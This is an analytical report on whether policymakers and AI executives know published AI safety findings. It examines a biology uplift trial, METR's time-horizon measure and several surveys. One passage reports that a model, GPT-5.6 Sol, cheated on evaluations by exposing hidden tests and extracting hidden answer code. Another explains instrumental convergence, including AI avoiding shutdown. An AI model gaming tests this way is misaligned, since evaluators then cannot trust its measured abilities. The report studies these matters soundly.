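# How accurately policymakers and AI company leaders know published AI safety and evaluation findings

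## What it means to know a research finding about AI

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and companies' decisions to release AI systems, rest partly on research into what those systems can do and how they behave. Few researchers have directly asked the people who make these laws and decisions whether they know that research. In this report, policymakers are legislators, regulators, and the officials and staff who advise them. AI company leaders are the executives and managers who decide how a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind builds, tests or releases its systems. Executives at companies that only buy AI systems, such as a bank that buys a chatbot, are not included.

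Alignment research asks whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and looks for ways to make them do so. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. Between them they produce scores on sets of tasks, counts of how often a model cheats or hides what it has done, and comparisons of people working with and without AI. Developers also use evaluations to rule on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released externally to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a ruling that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes in full. Some of this work has policymakers as its intended readers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out in 2023 to test leading models so that the public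 and policymakers could follow the pace of progress, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

A finding is a published, dated research result, definite enough for an examiner to mark an answer about it right or wrong. Much of what people believe about AI is too vague to mark this way. For example, "AI will help terrorists" may be a reasonable worry, but it isn't a finding.

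### Five states a person can be in

In February 2026, researchers at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, published a trial of whether language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) help beginners in a laboratory. Beginners who had the models did not complete the main sequence of tasks significantly more often than beginners who had only the internet. Someone might ask an adviser to a legislature's science committee what this trial found.

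A policymaker or AI company leader who has never heard of a finding is ignorant of it. Asked about it, she has no answer or can only guess. If the question offers "yes" and "no", she may guess correctly and score a point without knowing the finding.

Or she may be certain that the models tripled the beginners' success rate. This is misbelief, a confident but wrong belief about what a study found. She could have formed it without being careless, perhaps by reading, correctly, that language models outscore experts on written biology tests and unconsciously assuming a similar result in the laboratory.

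Knowledge of a finding can become outdated. Suppose the adviser is asked how fast AI systems are improving at software work, and she answers that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every seven months. METR reported that figure in March 2025 for the period since 2019. In January 2026, it put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at 131 days. The adviser remembers the earlier finding accurately, but it is more than a year old as an account of the current pace.

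In the fourth version, she states the trial's result correctly but rejects it or its relevance to her work. She says that the models date from mid-2025, that most of the beginners were undergraduates, and that the bill she is considering concerns systems that will exist in 2028. This is disagreement, whether well or badly reasoned, and giving her the paper again will not change it.

Last, she may know the result, accept it as sound evidence about the models and people in the trial, and advise her committee accordingly. People who give briefings usually aim for both knowledge and acceptance. Accepting the result does not commit her to any policy, since two people can accept it and vote differently.

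The first distinction, between being uninformed and being misinformed, comes from research on voters. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) criticized political scientists for classing citizens who were confidently wrong as uninformed, along with those who had no idea. People who guess presumably err at random, so their errors cancel out in a large group, whereas people who share a wrong belief all err in the same direction. Kuklinski and Quirk's team also expected the misinformed to resist correction. They explained that people infer what they have not learned from what they already think, store the inference, and later cannot tell it from a fact they read. This explanation fits the adviser rather well. A study quoted by the blog Ethical Psychology gives some further support for treating guesses separately from confident errors.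 After a correction, people who had guessed, rightly or wrongly, revised their beliefs much as people who admitted ignorance did, while the confidently wrong were less likely to revise theirs.

Each of these states describes one person's relation to one finding, so the same adviser can be ignorant of one result and dispute another. The states sometimes overlap. Somebody may reject a study because of a claim it does not contain. That objection rests on a misbelief, which a questioner will notice only by asking both what the study reported and whether it is right.

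### The wet-lab trial

All five states presuppose an answer key, which is the set of answers that a test counts as correct, with the evidence for each. Preparing the key is trivial for a question about the number of judges on a court, but for AI research it is often the hardest part of the test, for reasons the Active Site trial illustrates.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process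 of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which participants had access to the models.

The study's preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

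The key is less simple than it looks so far, because very few people in either group finished, which left the trial weak. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that outside forecasters also expected far more help than the trial found. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio between the two groups' success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a large hindrance and a large benefit about equally well.

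The team afterwards pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the effect is positive. This analysis uses more of the evidence than the registered measure but deserves less weight because the team chose it after the fact. The group with language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference.

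Four officials who have all read the paper could give different answers to the test question "Do language models help beginners do dangerous laboratory work?" One answers no, based on the main result. Another says "somewhat", based on the pooled estimate. A third says models help with growing cells but haven't been shown to help with anything else. A fourth says nobody can tell from this trial what current models do, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for frontier models. Whichever answer the examiner picks, she will mark some of the officials wrong.

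The fourth official could also point to a later exercise that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2, excerpted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model, though no report in the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise does not overturn the finding, because it involved expert teams and because participants' opinions about a time limit are much weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But it does make "no help" a poor answer key for any question asked in the present tense.

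### METR's time horizon

The trial has one set of numbers and several fair readings. With METR's time horizon even the number moves.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length means the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks against the clock, and estimates the time where it has no usable attempt. A model then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task of human length *t*:

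P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1. A model with a headline horizon of "twelve hours" is therefore fairly dependable only on much shorter tasks.

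METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is, but people misread it often enough that METR has published corrections. A January note from METR (2026) begins its list of misreadings with the idea that the horizon is how long an AI can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An official who tells a hearing that METR found an AI able to work alone for twelve hours has a misbelief, though the measure's name makes it a natural one.

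The difficulty for an examiner became acute with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June before its release. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one case it put code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs, and published all three options.

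| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Its tasks do not support reliable estimates above 16 hours, and discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. An examiner who asks "How long is GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon?" might accept only 11.3 hours, because that figure follows the usual method. An official who replied that METR could not say would then be marked wrong, even though she understood the post better than anyone who memorised the figure.

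GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case, but other models' time-horizon estimates also depend on the tasks and analysis used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR's public page had entries up to May, but an answer further down still gave GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, so even a careful reader could take the older value from METR's own page. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The same note gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on only the tasks METR keeps private.

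### What makes a question fair

Both cases can be fixed by asking what somebody reported instead of what is true. An attributed question names the study or body that reported the finding, for example, "According to the trial that Active Site published in February 2026, did beginners with language models complete the core tasks significantly more often than beginners without them?" The answer is no, and all four officials who read the paper can give it, including the one who thinks the trial is irrelevant.

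A question about a finding needs a date or a version as well as a named source. "What is METR's time horizon for GPT-5?", for example, has two answers. Dates matter more as the research speeds up. On 20 November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A question about "METR's latest results" written at the start of that month would have needed checking by the end of it.

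The item must also state the measure. For the trial, that is completion of the core tasks, not progress through the steps. For a time horizon, the item must give the level of reliability and, after GPT-5.6 Sol, how cheating was treated. Different measures can give opposite results for the same models. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, though two of them lead its own index of AI capabilities. "Which models did Epoch find most capable?" and "Did Epoch find any model good enough to employ?" are both fair questions, but "Did Epoch find that AI is good at its job?" isn't, because it doesn't specify a measure.

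Finally, specialists must agree on what the source reported, even if they disagree about whether it is right, as they do about METR's measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, accepts for the sake of argument that METR made its graph carefully, but objects that a 50% success rate gives no information about reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter pieces of real work than extrapolations from the chart imply. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. All three could correctly answer the same attributed question about METR's published figures, so a test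 that scored Marcus or Naam as ignorant would be measuring their opinions.

How exact an answer must be is a smaller decision, but it affects the results. Kuklinski and colleagues gave Illinois residents a multiple-choice quiz on welfare and found that 90% of those who gave an answer were wrong about its share of the federal budget. Under a lenient key that accepted 5% as well as the true 1%, nearly two-thirds still grossly overestimated the share, so the conclusion held but was much less striking. For the wet-lab trial, an official who says "about one in twenty in both groups" surely knows the finding, and a key that requires 5.2% and 6.6% would test her memory for decimals.

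A regulator who learned the substance of METR's work from a colleague, but not METR's name, will fail an item that depends on recognizing the name. Such an item measures familiarity with a publication, which is narrower than understanding the technology. For policymakers the two are probably fairly similar, because much of the information available to them is published work.

AI company leaders can know more about a finding than its published version contains. OpenAI gave METR information about internal incidents that the public has not seen, and its communications and legal staff reviewed METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, sometimes well after it started measuring. In November 2026 METR reported on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice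 their earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the work drew on unreleased models, and that METR noted that some of the findings behind its conclusions on risk had been redacted. Anthropic's leaders can presumably read the material left out of the public version.

If an executive at Anthropic misstates an estimate that METR published about her company's models, she may be careless about the literature, or she may be describing a newer system that outsiders have never tested. Her answer is wrong about the publication in either case. To judge whether she is also wrong about the technology, an examiner would also need the unpublished results. Without them, the examiner can record only that she did not know what METR had published.

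## What surveys of officials, executives and AI professionals have measured

Researchers who survey officials and executives about AI rarely ask factual questions and score the answers. They have mostly asked for opinions, which can't be scored as right or wrong. Some have asked people to rate how familiar they are with a subject, but nobody else can check how familiar a person feels. Researchers could use a questionnaire to test whether a legislator has heard of a published result, and they wouldn't need a company's private files to do it.

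None of the four surveys closest to this subject asked a legislator or an AI company leader about a published AI safety finding. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed the offices of state legislators. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people who work in machine learning how well they knew eight technical terms. The accounting and consulting firm EY gave executives a short test, published the results in *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* and described its method in a press release, *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025).

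| Survey | Who answered | Replies | Response rate | Item closest to knowledge | What the item measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | Local elected officials, 2022 and 2023 | 524 and 504 | None stated | Feeling "adequately informed" to decide about AI | Self-rating |
| Jacobson and colleagues | State legislators or their staff, from December 2021 | 129 | About 2% | How much they had heard about AI | Self-rating, no result reported |
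| Field | Machine-learning and AI safety professionals | 111 | About 10% | Familiarity with eight terms | Self-rating |
| EY | Executives of companies with revenue above $1 billion, 2025 | 975 | None stated | Matching controls to five risks | Tested knowledge, with EY's own key |

### Local officials and state legislators

Officials have answered far fewer surveys about AI than the general public has. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 690 local officials about the adoption of technologies such as self-driving cars. For their own survey, they used CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local and state officials for researchers. CivicPulse drew separate random samples of elected officials from places with more than 1,000 residents in late spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and a year later, after it.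 Officials in both samples answered the same questions. The median municipality in the 2022 sample had only 5,030 residents. The team warn that officials who took part may differ from those who did not, and that the results may not hold for state or federal policymakers.

Nearly all the questions were about expected effects or preferred policies. Across both waves, 83% of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance, and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% in a year. These answers are not evidence of how well officials know evaluation findings, because an official can favour or oppose safety rules with or without having read any.

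The "don't know" answers are not clear evidence of ignorance either. Of the officials, 26% didn't know how AI would affect the number of international conflicts, and 20% didn't know how it would affect local inequality. But the questions were about the years 2025 to 2050, so nobody knows the answers, and an expert might reasonably choose "don't know" too. Hatz and colleagues accept that some of this uncertainty may come from the difficulty of forecasting. Their paper is also inconsistent about when respondents could choose "don't know". According to its methods section, the option was not available for questions about effects beyond the local community, including the one about conflicts, yet the results section gives percentages for it.

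In the main statistical analysis, the team recoded "don't know" as the neutral midpoint of the scale, so an official who answered "don't know" about inequality was counted as expecting no change. The team acknowledges this problem, and its significant results held in a second analysis that treated these answers as missing. The recoding probably did little harm in a study of attitudes, but a study of what officials don't know would have to count these answers separately.

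One item did ask officials whether, if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, they "would feel adequately informed to do so". Only 30% agreed. The share who did not feel adequately informed is 52% in the paper's summary and 54% in its results section.

To answer that item, an official must compare what she knows with what she thinks her job requires, and the researchers can see neither. A township supervisor who pictures a decision about licence-plate cameras may feel unprepared because she knows nothing about procurement law, or well prepared because the vendor gave a clear presentation. Most of the officials (57%) thought their governments unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so many of them were rating their readiness for a decision they did not expect. Reading the research could even lower the rating, because an official who had worked through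 the Active Site trial might feel less informed than before.

The item may still give some indication of how many officials were uninformed rather than misinformed. People who are confidently wrong presumably feel informed. If so, the 52% or 54% are mostly people who knew they lacked answers, and any misinformed officials are among the 30%, along with the knowledgeable ones. But this is an inference about knowledge of AI in general and doesn't show what officials knew about any particular finding. Both waves also took place before METR published its time horizon and Active Site ran its trial.

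State legislators are more directly involved in AI regulation, but there is less evidence about them. In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators as a follow-up to an earlier field experiment, and 129 offices completed it. The first question let staff members answer on a legislator's behalf, so the "129 state legislators" in the paper include an unknown number of aides. Nobody replied from six states, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered.

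With 129 replies, a result of 65% has a margin of sampling error of about eight percentage points. The 98% nonresponse rate is a much bigger problem. Jacobson's team compared their sample with all state legislators and found it fairly representative in sex, chamber and length of service, but with too many Republicans (65%, against 54% of all legislators). None of these comparisons concerns knowledge of AI. An office that already follows the subject is probably more likely to open an email about it. If so, even a good knowledge test sent this way would have made legislatures look better informed than they are.

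The questionnaire included an item on how much the respondent had heard about AI "before today", with four options from "nothing at all" to "a lot". The paper gives no results for this item. The results it reports are about attitudes. For example, 96% wanted careful management of AI, and 73% chose the view that its social and ethical risks are a major concern over the view that they will not be too difficult to address.

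Some of the items also gave respondents the information that a knowledge test would have asked for. Before the question about predictive policing, respondents read that some police departments use AI to predict where crime will happen, and that civil rights groups and some researchers argue that this only increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods. After reading this, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans said the risks outweighed the benefits. Giving everyone the same short briefing is sensible for comparing attitudes, but the answers don't show what the legislators knew beforehand.

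Another item combined a claim about knowledge with a policy position. Respondents chose between the view that "it is too soon to regulate AI; we don't know enough about it yet" and the view that waiting is too risky, and 65% chose to start regulating now. Neither option fits a legislator who thinks that nobody knows enough about AI and that this is a reason to regulate it. The answers also don't show whether respondents took "we" to mean researchers, legislatures or themselves.

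### How well AI professionals say they know eight terms

Field directly asked AI professionals, rather than officials or executives, how familiar they were with alignment research. He emailed 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. He also invited researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, an AI safety programme that supported his work, and they make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. He received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%.

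Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning on a five-step scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, know it well. Field chose the terms so that each set ranged from widely known to highly specialised.

The AI alignment problem, the best known of the safety terms, is what alignment research tries to solve. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. For instance, a manager who can't follow the code an AI system writes needs another way to tell whether it does what she asked. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with quite different goals to adopt the same intermediate goals. A system built to cure diseases and one built to win at chess would both fail if somebody switched them off, so each has a reason to avoid being switched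 off. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had longer to reflect.

Among the machine-learning terms, logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and METR's time-horizon curve is an example. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. A Markov random field represents many uncertain quantities, such as the pixels of an image, when each depends directly only on its neighbours.

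| Term | Never or only heard of it, all respondents | Never or only heard of it, academics | Know it well or fairly well, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 80% | 8% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% | not given |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% | not given |
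| Empirical risk minimization | 43% | 26% | not given |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% | not given |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his table implies that at least 37% had. In the table, 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. His results section gives 21% as the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. He repeats the mistake in the discussion, where he also makes it with the 8% figure for coherent extrapolated volition.

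The error in the abstract matters more here than it would in most reports, because this report is about how accurately people know published findings. An adviser who read only the abstract would wrongly say that about a fifth of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence. If the examiner had also taken the answer key from the abstract, the examiner would mark an adviser who had read the whole paper wrong.

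The machine-learning terms provide an unplanned check on the self-ratings, and they suggest that people can know an idea but rate themselves low on the term for it. In a sample of machine-learning professionals, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard of it. Yet the term refers to minimizing average error on training data, which almost anyone who trains a neural network does, so few of them can have been unfamiliar with the idea. People who rated themselves low on the safety terms may also know the ideas behind them.

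Field's results include an example of this. In his survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and 63% had at most heard of that term. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of the sample held roughly this belief but had at most heard of the term.

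Self-ratings can also be too high, and this survey could not detect that. Field did not ask anyone to define or use a term, and the list included no invented term, which would have given a rough idea of how many people claim to know things they don't. People also use the scale differently. Someone who works on scalable oversight every day may tick only "a fair amount" because they know how much of it is unsolved, while someone who has read one blog post about it may tick "know it well".

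More basically, the survey measured how many AI safety terms respondents thought they knew, not whether they knew the field's findings. A respondent could explain instrumental convergence without having heard of any experiment on whether AI models resist being switched off, or could know the experiments but not the term. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal, so there is no result to know. Much of the field's evidence has also been published without these terms.

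Even if most machine-learning researchers barely know scalable oversight, policymakers don't necessarily know it less. The average legislator may, but this is much less clear for the people who matter most to a particular bill. A researcher who works on computer vision has no professional need for the term, whereas an aide drafting a law on frontier AI may have heard it in several briefings.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

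Field found that the respondents least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with safety concepts. He suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, though the evidence for this is weak even among the professionals he surveyed. If it were also true of policymakers, it would suggest that those who dismiss a finding are more likely to be unaware of it than to have considered and rejected it.

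Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a modest correlation, −0.23, with agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Squaring that figure gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field concludes that the relationship between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but a correlation this small doesn't support that.

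He also found that 15% of respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, against 41% of the others. The gap is large, but the first group was 23% of 111 people, or about 25, so the 15% is about four respondents. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, against 41% of the rest. These groups had about 23 and 88 people, so a rough 95% interval for the 12-point difference runs from -9 to +33 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

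Even if the correlation between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI is real, the causation could run the other way. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, and they learn the terms as they read. People who think the danger is imaginary have less reason to. Similarly, most people who doubt astrology have never learned its technical terms, but nobody assumes that this is why they doubt it.

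A third factor could produce both unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts and low concern about catastrophe. Field describes two clusters of beliefs among his respondents, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. An engineer who regards AI as ordinary software will see little point in studying how to oversee machines cleverer than people, and will also worry little about catastrophe. Teaching her what "scalable oversight" means might not change her view of what AI is.

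Most of the safety researchers entered Field's sample through a fellowship whose members have chosen to work on AI risk, so they both know the terms and take the risk seriously. There were also very few of them. Field's published shares by occupation (66.3% academic, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety and 8.1% other) don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 111, but they fit 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, which suggests that the other 25 did not give an occupation. His averages for the safety researchers' beliefs are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to be based on seven people's answers.

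Seven people can do a lot to a correlation if they are extreme on both measures. When two groups differ and nothing else connects the measures, the correlation has the size

r = p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

where p is the smaller group's share of the sample, and d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the groups' averages on the two measures, in standard deviations. Here p is 7/86. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 and everyone else about 3.27, a gap of 1.43 standard deviations. Their lead in familiarity with instrumental convergence isn't given as a number. If it was 1.5 standard deviations, the seven would produce a correlation of −0.16 by themselves. If it was two, they would produce −0.21, nearly all of what Field found, even if familiarity and concern had no connection at all among the academics and engineers. Recalculating the correlation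 without the safety researchers would show how much of it they account for.

About 14 respondents worked in industry, the group most relevant to a study of AI companies. They were engineers and researchers, and nothing indicates that any of them decided how a company tests or releases its systems. On average, they agreed more than the academics did that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27). They also disagreed more firmly than either of the other groups that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. These averages are very uncertain with so few people, but they suggest that someone can think catastrophic risks are overstated and still value safety work.

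The survey included a small experiment that bears more directly on whether ignorance causes scepticism. If it does, respondents should become less sceptical after reading a text that fills some of the gaps in their knowledge. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were excerpts from writing by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner on AI in the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading.

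Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article. Field takes this as a sign that people's views of AI are hard to change, which is in tension with his suggestion that the sceptics mainly lack information. But the experiment is only weak evidence against that suggestion. The texts took less than five minutes to read and were mostly arguments about the future, so a sceptic could finish one still unaware of any experimental result. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, so the comparison between texts could have detected only a large effect.

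Some of the written comments came from people who plainly knew the arguments and rejected them. One respondent objected to predicting human-level AI by extrapolating improvements in computing, and compared the method to old forecasts based on counting transistors. Another wrote that neural networks could never produce general intelligence. These comments show that disagreement accounts for some of the scepticism in Field's sample. His correlation doesn't measure how much, and he printed only a selection of the comments, so they can't be used to estimate how common such objections are.

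### EY's test of executives

Of the four surveys, only EY's checked whether answers were correct. Between July and September 2025, EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all with some responsibility for AI at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Among other things, it asked them to match five AI risks with the safeguards a company should use against each. The companies came from all major sectors, so the sample is essentially firms that use AI, though a few may also develop it.

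EY's headline result is that 12% of respondents, about 117 people, answered correctly about all five risks. EY's fuller article says that 12% "got them all right", and the scores it gives for chief information and technology officers are also for all five. The press release says that "on average" 12% of respondents answered correctly when asked about the five risks, which a reader could easily take to mean that 88% got the typical question wrong.

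A perfect score on five questions is a demanding standard. If every executive had the same chance *p* of choosing the right controls for any one risk, and the answers were independent, then *p*⁵ = 0.12 and *p* is about 0.65. So 12% would get all five right even if executives chose the right controls for about two risks in three on average. The same calculation makes the differences between EY's scores for particular jobs look smaller.

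| Role | All five right | Implied share right per risk, if answers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information and technology officers | about 25% | 76% |
| Chief AI and digital officers | 15% | 68% |
| All respondents | 12% | 65% |
| Chief risk officers | 11% | 64% |
| Chief executives and chief operating officers | 6% | 57% |
| Chief marketing officers | 3% | 50% |

The answers were probably not independent, because someone who knows the right control for one risk is more likely to know the others. Such people raise the number of perfect scores more than they raise the average, so the true share of correct answers per risk could be well below 65%. The average could be anywhere from 12%, if everyone who missed a perfect score got nothing right, to 82%, if they all got four out of five. EY could narrow this range by publishing the average score for each risk.

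The differences between jobs also need careful interpretation. If the 975 respondents were spread evenly over the 10 or 11 roles, each role had about 90 people. EY expresses concern that chief risk officers scored slightly below average, at 11% against 12%, but in a group of 90 that is a difference of about one person. The gap between technology officers and chief executives, roughly 22 perfect scores against 5, is more convincing. One would expect such a gap in a company that divides its work sensibly, and a chief executive who would fail the test may work with a technology officer who would pass.

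Neither account of the survey gives the five risks, the list of controls or the answers that counted as right. This is a serious gap, because the right answers are a matter of professional judgment. To prevent biased outputs, one competent manager might test the training data and another might have staff review the decisions. If EY accepted only one of these answers, the other manager would have missed a perfect score despite giving a defensible answer. The published scores therefore don't distinguish between people who guessed, people who were confidently wrong, and people whose defensible answers differed from EY's. As far as the descriptions show, none of the questions concerned a research finding about AI systems.

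EY also has a commercial interest in a low score, since it sells consulting and assurance services, and in the same article it urges companies to fill gaps in executives' knowledge with targeted training. This interest doesn't make the 12% figure false, but it gives readers reason to ask why EY published the share of perfect scores and left out the average.

EY argues that the lack of awareness has consequences. Companies that lost more than $10 million to AI risks reported having, on average, 4.5 of 10 correct controls in place, while companies that lost $1 million or less reported 6.4. But these figures cover the controls companies had installed, not what individual executives could match on the test. An executive may know the right control but lack the budget for it. Companies that use AI more heavily may also lose more money regardless of their controls. To connect knowledge with losses,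 EY would need to compare companies' losses by their executives' test scores, and it does not report that comparison.

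## Tests of decision-makers' knowledge of research in other fields

Researchers in other fields have asked decision-makers factual questions and published the answers they counted as correct, which EY did not do for its executives. The closest parallel to a test on AI findings comes from climate science. Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*, asked 100 British members of parliament (MPs) about one finding from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research. The finding, reported in 2022, was that global greenhouse gas emissions had to peak by 2025 to leave a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

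### British MPs and the 2025 deadline

MPs could easily have learned of this finding. The BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Economist* all covered it, and one of the report's lead authors called it "a bit of a bombshell". Kenny and Geese regarded British MPs as among the most likely in the world to know the IPCC's main findings, because Britain had passed an influential climate law in 2008 and co-hosted the UN climate conference in 2021.

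In September and October 2023, the polling company Savanta told its panel of MPs that a 2022 IPCC report had given a timescale by which emissions must peak to limit warming to 1.5 °C, and asked, "When do you think this is?" It asked anyone who was unsure to give a best guess. The six options ran from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, with no "don't know" option. Another polling company asked 2,002 members of the British public the same question a few weeks later.

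| Answer | All MPs | British public | Conservative MPs | Labour MPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (correct) | 14.9% | 14.2% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| 2030 | 30.8% | 31.8% | 26.6% | 36.2% |
| 2035 | 23.3% | 19.8% | 28.9% | 13.1% |
| 2040 | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 12.1% |
| 2045 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 2050 | 16.3% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 12.2% |

MPs did about as well as voters. Savanta does not invite ministers, who may not give opinions that differ from government policy, so it did not test the MPs with the most direct power over emissions.

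Some of the 14.9% presumably guessed. Examiners often correct for guessing by assuming that everybody either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If a share *k* of people know the answer to a question with *m* options, the share who get it right is

p = k + (1 − k)/m

because everyone who knows is right, and so is one in *m* of the rest. Solving for *k* gives

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

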